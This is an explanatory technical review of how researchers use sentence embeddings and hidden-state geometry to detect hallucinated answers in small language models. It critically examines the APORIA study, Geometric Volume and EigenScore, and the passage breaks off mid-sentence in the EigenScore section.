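# Geometric signs of hallucination in small language models, and whether internal representations reveal factual errors

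## Hallucination in small models and the places where geometry is measured

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the preceding text. It writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities, and nothing in that procedure checks whether the finished sentence is true. Language models therefore sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce fluent, plausible answers that are factually wrong or unsupported by the text they received. An unsupported statement can still be true, as when a summary adds a correct fact that the document doesn't contain. Most research on geometry uses plain factual questions, where only the truth of the answer matters.

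A false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell them apart. Some of these are geometric. Software can represent a finished answer, or an intermediate step of the model's computation, as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If the points for wrong answers lie further apart than the points for right ones, or in a different region, that difference is a geometric signature of error, and a detector might use it. Small models are well suited to this research because they err often and anyone can download them and read their internal values.

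### How a model comes to give a wrong answer

In the simplest case of hallucination, the model lacks the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Presumably nothing in the model links Kalai to a date, so its answers get little right beyond the form of a birthday.

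In other cases, some samples give the right answer and others give a false one. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) call this retrieval instability in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*. In their example, some answers correctly named the World Food Programme as the winner of the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize, while another named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Al Gore, who shared the 2007 prize.

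A model can also give the same false answer in nearly every sample. These consistent errors can come from the training text. If enough web pages repeat a misconception, a model trained to imitate web pages will repeat it too.

Missing facts and unstable recall both tend to scatter a model's answers, but a stable falsehood does not, so a geometric detector that looks for scatter would miss it.

It is hard to tell whether a model lacks a fact or recalls it unreliably. Ricco and colleagues restrict their analysis to questions that a model answers correctly several times, and infer that the model knows the answers. This is reasonable for the Nobel Prize in Literature, since a guess will rarely be right. But their questions also include which country hosted the G7 summit. A model with no memory of the event, picking evenly among seven countries, would be right about 21 times in 150. Occasional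 correct answers are evidence of knowledge only to the extent that they occur more often than guessing would produce, and that rate varies by question.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model so often does not answer "I don't know", although it always could, with one argument for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Kalai and colleagues compare the writing of valid text with a task that looks easier, namely judging whether a given string is valid. Suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random members of E, and use the model as the judge: it accepts a string if it assigns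 it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_IIV is its error rate when classifying strings as valid or invalid (IIV stands for "Is It Valid"). δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability the model assigns to the strings it accepts as valid and how often such strings actually occur.

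The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test, which gives each wrong string a weight of 1/(2|E|). The judge accepts a string only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so the probability of any wrong string it accepts is more than twice that string's weight in the test. The judge can also err by rejecting valid strings. A calibrated model puts about as much probability on strings below this threshold as the real distribution does, but the valid strings there can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must fall on errors.

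The bound is strong for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a special case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

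None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answers only from a fixed list and declines all other questions never hallucinates. The bound does not constrain it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text.

The second stage, post-training, partly teaches a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the shortfall, because most award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 90% chance of being right.

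The theory predicts wrong answers but explains little about unstable recall, which involves facts the model did learn. It also isn't specific to small models. Size would matter in a variant of the bound for models that cannot fit the distribution well, and a network with fewer parameters has less capacity to store rare facts.

### Small models and how often they err

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. There is no agreed limit for a "small" model. Ricco and colleagues studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a range of 4 to 40 billion in its listing *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. Here, "small" means up to about 32 billion parameters.

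People use small models because they can run them on their own machines. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter model needs roughly 6 GB of memory when its parameters are compressed to 4 bits each, and the 4-billion version needs about 3 GB, little enough for laptops and phones. The model-hosting company Hugging Face, in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), recommends Meta's 30-billion-parameter model for local use for privacy and cost reasons. Alibaba and Meta both publish the weights (the parameters themselves) under a permissive licence, and researchers need the weights to examine a model's internals.

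Small models are weakest at factual recall. AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. In March 2026, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 12.8% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 80%, while the 9-billion-parameter model reached 14.7% and 82%. Each model therefore gave wrong answers to about 70% of the questions. The best accuracy in the benchmark's September 2026 edition was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

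Better reasoning has not closed this gap. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared two small models with settings of GPT-5 that match them on a composite of many tests. The net score on AA-Omniscience is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The small models scored −42 and −45, and GPT-5 scored −10.

However, size does not determine the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports a rate of 82% for Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer and 49% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, though Muse Glimmer's accuracy matched that of its peers. Most of that difference must come from how often each model declines to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the September edition, at 1%. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points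 out, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with limited ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

The choice of denominator also changes hallucination rates considerably. *$S^3$* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model got 826 right and 3,384 wrong, and left 116 unanswered. *$S^3$* divides the wrong answers by all attempted ones and reports a rate of 80.4%. The AA-Omniscience formula would give 96.7% for the same responses. Rates from different benchmarks can be compared only after checking what each one divides by.

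### From a question to an answer

Software first splits the Nobel question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its token embedding, in a table. This table doesn't change after training, so a given token has the same embedding in every question.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen in models of this size. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then passes through a small network. The layer adds the results of both steps to the token's existing vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state at the end of the question depends on the whole question. If the model has stored something about the World Food Programme and this prize,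 that hidden state may contain some trace of it before the answer begins.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into one score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature T concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer ends. Ricco and colleagues set T = 1 and sampled from at most the 50 most likely tokens, excluding the least likely ones that together held a tenth of the probability.

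Because each draw becomes part of the input for the next, an error can start with a word that states no fact. In the wrong Nobel answer, the phrase "awarded jointly to two organizations" comes before any name. After it, the true answer, a single laureate, no longer fits the sentence. A different draw within that phrase might have led to the World Food Programme. Repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times, shows where answers diverge like this.

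### Three spaces

Work on the "geometry" of hallucination measures distances and directions in three quite different places.

| Space | What one vector stands for | Where it comes from | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | A whole finished answer | A separate encoder model that reads the text afterwards | Only the text |
| Hidden states | One token at one layer, in its context | The language model itself, as it reads or writes | Access to the model's internals |
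| Token embeddings | One vocabulary entry, whatever the context | A fixed table inside the language model | The model's weights |

A sentence embedding places texts of similar meaning close together. It is easy to obtain, even for a model available only through a company's interface, but the encoder has no access to the process that produced the answer. Hidden states are the only vectors of these kinds that belong to the computation behind a particular answer. This makes them well suited to probes, small classifiers that learn to predict correctness from a model's internal values. The token table holds the same vectors whether the model answers correctly or not, so it can separate true answers from false ones only by the words they contain.

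The best-known study of small models, by Ricco and colleagues, measured sentence embeddings. An encoder turned each finished answer into 384 numbers, and every distance in the study is between these embeddings. They state that they did not analyse internal states. They did not save them either, so when they compared their method with INSIDE, a detector that works on hidden states, they had to give it sentence embeddings instead. Their findings describe what small models write, and may suggest hypotheses about what happens inside the models, but are not direct evidence for those hypotheses.

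### How to read a detector's score

Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and gets 80 wrong. Suppose also that a detector flags 64 of the 80 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 4 of the 20 right ones.

Accuracy is the share of answers that the detector labels correctly. The detector flags 64 errors and leaves 16 right answers unflagged, for an accuracy of 80%. The majority-class baseline, which gives every answer the more common label, also scores 80% by labeling every answer an error.

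F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 64 of 68) and recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged, here 64 of 80). The detector's F1 is about 0.86 and the baseline's is 0.89, so on this measure the detector looks worse than no detector. F1 also depends on which label is the target. If the target is right answers, the detector's F1 drops to 0.62 and the baseline's to zero.

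AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The detector ranks 1,024 of them correctly and ties on 512, so its AUROC is 1,280/1,600, or 0.80. The baseline gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Of these measures, only AUROC shows that the detector's scores help separate wrong answers from right ones.

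*MUCH* (2025) tested five detectors that use a model's own uncertainty to spot false claims in answers from four small models. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.77. The fastest detector added about 0.5% to generation time, and the best more than doubled it. These results are a baseline for geometric methods, which have to offer something more to justify their computation.

AUROC can also mislead when the pairs it compares mix answers to different questions. A detector can then score well by recognising hard questions, even if it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Before relying on a study's score, it is therefore worth checking whether the study compares answers within a question or across questions.

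## How widely repeated answers scatter in meaning

A small model that answers the same question 150 times will vary its wording, its details and often the fact itself. If its wrong answers differ from one another more than its right ones do, the spread of the answers is a clue to whether they are true. Ricco and colleagues measured that spread in ten small models with a framework they call APORIA and found, as they expected, that wrong answers varied more. How useful this difference is for detecting errors depends on what causes it and on how well a much cruder rule would have done.

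### Agreement between samples

Earlier detectors treated agreement as a sign of truth. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, checks each sentence of an answer against further answers from the same model. A fact the model has learned should appear in most samples, while an invented one should be missing or contradicted. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to measure this agreement: comparing word vectors, checking whether questions about the texts get the same answers, looking for shared word sequences, using a classifier to judge whether one text contradicts another (natural language inference, or NLI), and asking a language model. Manakul and colleagues worked with 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about people. Asking a language model gave the best results but needed a lot of computation.

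Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, scores the whole set of answers. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then computes

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with a single meaning have an entropy of 0. If nine share a meaning and one differs, the entropy is 0.33, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

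Entropy doesn't measure how much the meanings differ. Two groups of answers count as equally distinct whether they disagree only about a date or about everything. Distances between sentence embeddings reflect the size of the difference, and they can be computed without first grouping the answers by meaning.

### The answers and their labels

Ricco and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES-300K from 100 question templates, each filled in once with 2020 and once with 2022. Fifty-eight templates concern sport, 24 entertainment, and 18 other matters such as Nobel Prizes and summits. Each of ten models answered all 200 questions 150 times, giving 300,000 answers. All ten are base models, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The researchers prompted them to answer extensively and add details, which gave the models many chances to make errors.

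Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each answer as genuine, hallucinated or "not known". Answers that did not address the question counted as hallucinated. Ricco and colleagues discarded the "not known" answers (0.7%). They also discarded every combination of model and question with fewer than five genuine or fewer than five hallucinated answers, about 22% of the total. This left 231,473 answers. The second filter removes questions that a model gets wrong nearly every time, so the results include almost no consistent errors.

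A few questions have no correct answer. Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest had no winners in 2020 because both were cancelled due to the pandemic. The filter should catch most such cases, provided the judge has that information.

Two doctoral students checked 1,000 of Claude's labels, and the final human verdict agreed with 87.9% of them. In 117 of the 121 disagreements, Claude had marked an answer as hallucinated that the humans considered correct. Ricco and colleagues report that 15.7% of the answers in this sample were correct, but it isn't clear whose labels they counted. Claude missed 43% of the correct answers if they counted its labels, or 75% if they counted the humans'. Either way, at least 12% of the answers in the "hallucinated" class are correct.

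Ricco and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, since correct answers in the wrong class should blur any difference between the classes. That would follow if the mistakes were random. But in 40 of the 121 disagreements the answer was correct and included extra information, in 27 it contained a minor slip, and in 11 it repeated the question. Such answers probably scatter more than short, clean ones. If Claude moves them out of the genuine class, the remaining answers look more tightly clustered than correct answers are as a whole, which could exaggerate the difference between the classes.

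### Comparing the distances

For each model and question, APORIA computes the straight-line distance between the embeddings of every pair of answers. It sorts these distances into three collections: those between two genuine answers (D_GG), between two hallucinated ones (D_HH), and between one of each (D_GH). With 30 genuine and 120 hallucinated answers, the collections contain 435, 7,140 and 3,600 distances.

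To compare D_GG with D_HH, Ricco and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the values in one collection to turn it into the other. For two lists of equal length n, one sorts both and averages the gaps:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th smallest values in each list. For lists of different lengths, one compares matching quantiles. Suppose three genuine answers lie 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 apart, and three hallucinated ones 1, 1.5 and 2.5 apart. The gaps are 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1, so W is 1.4.

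Any two groups of answers will differ somewhat by chance, so W is above zero even when the labels are arbitrary. Ricco and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels 100 times for each model and question and recomputed W each time. W averaged 1.02 with the real labels and 0.34 with shuffled ones.

They also report that the real value exceeded the average shuffled value in about 88% of cases, but this is a lenient criterion that meaningless labels would meet roughly half the time. Under the usual standard, which meaningless labels would meet only 5% of the time, the difference was significant in 65.4% of cases. The Mann–Whitney test gave a higher figure, 83.7%, but unlike the shuffling test, it treats the distances as independent of each other. They aren't, because every answer contributes to many of them.

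A rate of 65% is still far higher than chance would produce, so the labels correspond to a real difference in spread. But detecting that difference takes many samples. With 20 answers per question instead of 150, the shuffling test was significant in only 21% of cases.

Shuffling keeps the size of each class fixed, so unequal numbers of right and wrong answers can't explain the result. Ricco and colleagues also grouped the questions by their mix of answers. D_GG and D_HH differed significantly for all ten models when the mix was balanced or mostly genuine, but for only six when most answers were hallucinated. The four exceptions were Gemma-2-9B, Yi-1.5-9B, SOLAR-10.7B and Gemma-2-27B. A mostly hallucinated mix is the most common case for small models, since about 81% of the retained answers are hallucinated.

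The difference is small even where it is reliable. Ricco and colleagues divide the typical distance between right and wrong answers by the typical distance between answers of the same kind, 2D_GH/(D_GG + D_HH). The ratio averages 1.13, so a right and a wrong answer are only 13% further apart than two answers of the same kind, which is too little to classify a single answer.

### The Fisher direction

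An embedding records everything about an answer, including its length, its style and which sport it is about. Most of this has nothing to do with truth, and it can swamp the part that does. Ricco and colleagues therefore look for a single line through the 384-dimensional space along which the two classes separate best, a technique that R. A. Fisher published in 1936. The Fisher direction is

v ∝ (S_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ_G − μ_H)

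Here μ_G and μ_H are the average embeddings of the genuine and hallucinated answers, so the last factor points from one centre to the other. S_W describes how much answers vary within their own class in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions where they vary widely. I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ limits the weight of directions where the sample happens to vary very little. A value of about 1.2 worked best for all ten models. Each answer x then becomes a single number, its position z = v·x on the line.

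Along this line, the average ratio of between-class to within-class distance rises from 1.13 to 7.26. The second figure is probably far too high, because there are at most 150 answers per question and 384 dimensions. With more dimensions than points, one can find a direction that separates almost any two groups, including random ones. The constant λ limits this effect but doesn't eliminate it. A fair ratio would be calculated from answers that weren't used to choose the direction. Ricco and colleagues describe held-out answers for their classifier but not for this ratio.

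The classifier's results suggest that the ratio would shrink on new answers. If the positions on the line formed two bell-shaped clusters of equal width, a ratio of 7.26 would put their centres about eight standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one answer in 10,000. The classifier gets about 13% of held-out answers wrong, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2 for the same idealised clusters. Real clusters are messier, and a few questions with very large ratios may pull up the average, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two ratios.

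Ricco and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other sentence encoders. The ratio was 7.2 and 7.4 with the two 384-dimensional encoders. It was 10.5 and 10.6 with the two 768-dimensional ones, but the classifier's F1 rose by only about one point. This is also consistent with extra dimensions mainly helping the direction fit the answers it came from.

Ricco and colleagues also had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, relabel the answers to one question. They report a correlation of 82% between the two sets of labels, and nearly identical ratios of 4.81 and 4.70. They conclude that the geometry withstands noisy labels, but a method that can separate almost any grouping would also give similar ratios. Recomputing the ratio with shuffled labels, as they did for the Wasserstein distance, would help distinguish between these explanations.

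### Spreading labels from a few answers to many

The classifier is called APORIA-LP, for label propagation. A judge labels some of the answers to a question, and the method labels the rest:

1. Compute the Fisher direction from the labelled answers and place all answers on the line.
2. For a new answer, collect its distances to the labelled genuine answers (Δ_G) and to the labelled hallucinated ones (Δ_H).
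3. Compare Δ_G with the distances among the genuine answers themselves (Δ_GG), and Δ_H with the distances among the hallucinated ones (Δ_HH), using the Wasserstein distance.
4. Label the answer hallucinated if W(Δ_GG, Δ_G) > W(Δ_HH, Δ_H), and genuine otherwise.

Suppose the labelled genuine answers are at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the hallucinated ones are at 2, 3 and 4.5, and a new answer is at 0.3. The new answer's distances to the genuine answers are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, while the distances between the genuine answers are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the discrepancy is 0.1. Its distances to the hallucinated answers are 1.7, 2.7 and 4.2, while the distances between those answers are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so the discrepancy is 1.2. The method labels the new answer genuine because its discrepancy with the genuine group is smaller.

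The rule accounts for how tight each group is, so it labels an answer at 1.5 hallucinated even though the answer is closer to the centre of the genuine group. The answer would be an outlier among the genuine answers, with a discrepancy of 1.03, but it fits the looser hallucinated group well, with a discrepancy of 0.33.

In the main test, Ricco and colleagues used two thirds of the answers to each question as labelled examples and tested on the remaining third, repeating this with 20 different splits. Accuracy averaged 87.2% and F1 averaged 90.7%.

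These figures look less impressive next to the majority-class baseline. The 81% hallucination rate covers the retained questions, which are the ones the classifier works on. (Each model's overall rate equals its two yearly rates weighted by the number of questions retained from each year.) Labelling every answer hallucinated would therefore give an accuracy of about 81%. With hallucinated answers as the target, precision would be 0.81 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of about 89%.

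| Model | Accuracy if every answer is labelled hallucinated | Accuracy of APORIA-LP | F1 if every answer is labelled hallucinated | F1 of APORIA-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.9% | 86.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 86.9% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.4% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 84.0% |
| Average of all ten | 80.9% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 90.7% |

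The baseline F1 scores come from each model's average hallucination rate. Calculating a baseline for each question and then averaging would give slightly lower scores, with a larger drop for Phi-4, whose hallucination rate varies most between questions.

For Mistral-7B, giving every answer the same label scores better than the classifier on both measures. Its average correct answer falls slightly on the hallucinated side of the decision rule. Phi-4 has the lowest F1 of the ten models, but the geometry adds the most for this model because its answers are more evenly split between correct and hallucinated. The F1 ranking mostly reflects how often each model hallucinates.

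Ricco and colleagues say that 30 to 50 labelled answers are enough for an F1 above 90%, but their own breakdown gives an average of 87.9% with 30 labels and 89.7% with 50. The method therefore needs around 50 labels to match the baseline of giving every answer the same label. With five labels, its F1 is 62.5%.

The Wasserstein rule itself also contributes little. On the same Fisher line, an ordinary linear regression reached 88.3% accuracy, slightly better than APORIA-LP. It did almost as well (87.8%) on the full embeddings without Fisher projection. Ricco and colleagues accept that the choice of classifier hardly matters and regard the geometric finding as their real contribution. The experiment does show that embeddings contain some information about which answers the judge will accept, and that this information carries over to held-out answers to the same question.

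The Fisher direction for one question does not carry over to other questions. For the same model, the average cosine between the Fisher directions of two questions was 0.058, where 1 means that the directions coincide and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05 in absolute value, so the directions for different questions are nearly unrelated. For the same question and two different models, the cosine was 0.145, which is still low.

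The simplest explanation is that each direction captures the content of one correct answer. For the 2020 Peace Prize, the direction would separate answers about the World Food Programme from answers about other laureates, which wouldn't help with a question about the Tour de France. Every new question therefore needs its own labels, and the judge must already know the correct answer to provide them. APORIA-LP can save money when labelling a large dataset of repeated answers, but it can't help someone who asks a model a question because they don't know the answer.

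APORIA-LP scored higher than three other detectors on SOCRATES-300K, but the comparison is uneven. APORIA-LP had up to 100 labelled answers to the same question from the same model, while the others had no labels of that kind, and Ricco and colleagues caution that the tasks differ. They measured an accuracy of 82.0% and an F1 of 89.8% for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, and 78.5% and 86.3% for semantic entropy, which they adapted to judge single answers. INSIDE, a method designed for hidden states, came last. SelfCheckGPT did about as well as giving every answer the same label, and semantic entropy did worse, so the comparison is weak evidence about any of these detectors.

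### Why correct answers would cluster

The questions Ricco and colleagues used would by themselves produce much of the looser spread of wrong answers that they interpret as a signature of hallucination. Nearly every question in SOCRATES-300K has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. Correct answers to the Tour de France question, for example, all name the same cyclist, while wrong ones can name any other. Texts that share a name are likely to have similar embeddings whether or not the name is right.

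None of the controls rules this out. The shuffling test shows that the labels matter, but not why. Balanced questions equalise the number of right and wrong answers, but the right ones still name one winner and the wrong ones several. The pattern isn't specific to one encoder, although all four encoders tested come from the same family. Ricco and colleagues also got nearly the same results after reducing words to their stems, so that "answered" and "answers" become identical, but stemming leaves the winner's name largely intact.

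A better control would compare the correct answers with the most common wrong answer. For example, if 20 samples name the right cyclist and 20 name the same wrong one, it would test whether the correct answers still lie closer together. Questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a Nobel laureate in physics", would also help. Their correct answers should scatter too, unless correctness itself makes answers cluster.

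The judge's instructions contribute to the same effect. Rambling text that never answers the question counts as hallucinated, so the hallucinated class includes all kinds of off-topic material, which base models not trained to follow instructions are prone to produce.

### Is it unstable recall?

Ricco and colleagues argue more broadly that these wrong answers come from unstable recall rather than missing knowledge, but their confidence varies. In the paper's introduction they describe the knowledge as "arguably present", while on the project page they call hallucinations "retrieval failures, not knowledge gaps".

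As the G7 example showed, occasional correct answers may be lucky guesses. The filter requires only five correct answers in 150 to keep a question in the study, and a model picking at random among 30 candidates would average that many.

Informed guesses succeed more often. One question asks who won the Wimbledon men's singles in 2022, and the answer is Novak Djokovic, who had won the tournament many times before. A model that had learned only that Djokovic often wins Wimbledon would guess correctly in many samples without any memory of the 2022 result, and its errors would reflect that missing knowledge.

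SOCRATES-300K includes a version of each question for two different years, so it can be used to test whether a model retrieves a memory of a specific year. A model that does so for 2022 should name the 2022 winner more often when the question is about 2022 than when it is about 2020. If it names that winner equally often for both years, it is relying on general popularity. Ricco and colleagues do not report this comparison.

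For some of the questions, the model may plausibly have stored the answer but recall it unreliably. It may instead have only partial evidence about the answer and spread its probability over several candidates, so that repeated sampling produces the same mixture of right and wrong answers. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and sentence embeddings can't distinguish between them.

### A second dataset

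Ricco and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset they call CoQA-89K. They took 199 questions from CoQA, a collection of conversational questions and answers, and had each of three models (OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B) answer every question 150 times. About 66% of the 89,550 answers count as hallucinated.

The shuffling test was significant for 91% of model-question pairs. The ratio of between-class to within-class distance was 2.11 in the original space and almost 80 on the Fisher line. APORIA-LP was 98.1% accurate, and it reached 91% accuracy with ten labelled answers.

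Much of this probably comes from the labels. Ricco and colleagues labelled the answers with ROUGE-L rather than a judge. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, and they counted scores of at least 0.5 as correct. If the reference is "white", the answer "It was white" scores 0.5 and counts as correct. "The cat was white" has one more unmatched word, so it scores 0.4 and counts as a hallucination, although it says the same thing.

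The embedding of such a short answer depends heavily on its words and length, which also determine its label, so the classifier can succeed by learning to recognise word overlap. The sampling settings make this easier. The models sampled at temperature 0.5 from only the five most likely tokens at each step, so many answers are probably identical. Identical answers always get the same ROUGE-L label, so a held-out answer is trivial to classify if it matches a labelled one.

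The replication shows that the method works on other models and another kind of question, where giving every answer the same label would be right only about two thirds of the time. But it is weak evidence that the geometry tracks truth. It also has little bearing on unstable recall, because CoQA's questions refer to a passage of text and a wrong answer may come from misreading the passage rather than from memory.

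### Measuring spread without labels

A detector for everyday use has to work on questions whose answers nobody has checked. To do this, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, use the spread of a model's answers. Their method obtains a default answer with little or no randomness, then samples 20 more at a temperature of 1. It embeds the 20 samples, reduces each embedding to 15 dimensions, and measures how much space the reduced embeddings occupy.

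For this it uses archetypal analysis, which looks for a few extreme points, or archetypes, such that every answer is approximately a mixture of them. The archetypes are the corners of a shape that encloses the answers, and the score, called Geometric Volume, is

H_G = (1/d) log(V + ε)

where V is the volume of the shape, d its number of dimensions, and ε a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If H_G exceeds a threshold, the method flags the default answer. Only the choice of threshold requires labelled examples.

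The volume V of a shape limits the entropy of any distribution confined to it. The entropy is highest, at log V, when the distribution fills the shape evenly. A small volume therefore guarantees that the answers' positions have low entropy, provided the shape encloses them all. Entropy can also be low when the volume is large, because the answers may crowd into one part of the shape.

Phillips and colleagues tested two small models, alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. These are the AUROCs of the small models on four sets of factual, scientific and medical questions:

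| Questions | Qwen3-8B, Geometric Volume | Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy | Llama-3.1-8B, Geometric Volume | Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.754 | 0.769 |
| ScienceQA | 0.672 | 0.589 | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| MedicalQA | 0.695 | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.720 |
| K-QA (patients' questions) | 0.698 | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.699 |

Geometric Volume is clearly better than guessing, but it beats semantic entropy in only three of these eight comparisons. Measuring distances therefore offers no consistent advantage over counting meanings for small models. The TriviaQA labels come from ROUGE-L, which Phillips and colleagues warn can penalise correct paraphrases and reward wrong answers for overlapping words.

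These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so they measure how well the volume identifies questions a model is likely to get wrong. To choose between answers to the same question, Phillips and colleagues built a second score, Geometric Suspicion. It combines an answer's average squared distance to its five nearest neighbours, its distance from the average of all 20 answers, and its reliance on archetypes that few other answers rely on. The method ranks the answers on each measure, merges the rankings, and replaces the default answer with the least suspicious sample.

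Phillips and colleagues tried this on questions where the 20 samples included both right and wrong answers. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the hallucination rate by 19 percentage points on K-QA and 8 on MedicalQA, but raised it by half a point on TriviaQA. When Qwen3-8B's default answer to a TriviaQA question was wrong, very few of its other samples were right, so there was seldom a better answer to choose. In a separate analysis of TriviaQA, the score's AUROC within a question was only 0.556, compared with about 0.75 for Geometric Volume across questions, so spread is far better at identifying hard questions than at identifying the wrong answers to them.

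A further analysis by Phillips and colleagues partly explains this weakness. They grouped questions by how many of the 20 sampled answers were wrong. When at most half were wrong, the wrong answers lay in sparser regions and further from the centre, as expected. When more than three quarters were wrong, the pattern reversed and the correct answers were the outliers.

This seems to contradict Ricco and colleagues, who found that correct answers cluster more tightly, but both findings can be true. Ricco and colleagues measured how far correct answers lie from each other, while Phillips and colleagues measured how far they lie from the whole batch. If only four of 20 answers are correct, the five nearest neighbours of a correct answer must include at least two wrong ones, however tightly the correct answers cluster. The wrong answers also largely determine where the centre of the batch lies.

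Without labels, a detector can use only distances within the whole batch. On SOCRATES-300K, where models give wrong answers 81% of the time on average, a rule that treats outliers as errors would therefore often reject the correct answers and keep the false ones.

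## How widely hidden states spread

A model computes hidden states as it produces an answer, so they may contain traces of an error that isn't apparent from the answer's wording. Several measures summarize the spread of hidden states as a single number without a trained classifier. EigenScore compares several answers to the same question, while the hidden score, the attention score and matrix entropy each use only one. All of them respond to some factual errors, but often respond more strongly to an answer's wording, length or topic.

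### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, looked for disagreement between samples in the model's hidden states. Their method samples K answers, usually ten, and takes one hidden state from each, at the answer's last token in the middle layer. It then builds a K × K matrix C from the dot products of these vectors, after subtracting from each vector the average of its own coordinates. An entry of C is large when two vectors point the same way. EigenScore is

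E = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

where I is the identity matrix, α is 0.001, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C + αI. These eigenvalues measure how far the vectors extend along K perpendicular directions. If all the answers agree, the vectors lie along a single direction. The other eigenvalues would then be zero without α, which keeps their logarithms finite.

Three answers that agree might have eigenvalues of 0.3, 0.001 and 0.001, whose natural logarithms average −5.0. Three that differ might have eigenvalues of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, whose logarithms average −1.7. A higher EigenScore means more disagreement, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of hallucination. They regard the score as a measure of entropy in the space of hidden states because, for bell-shaped data, the logarithm of the covariance determinant is twice the entropy plus a constant. Geometric Volume applies much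 the same idea to sentence embeddings.

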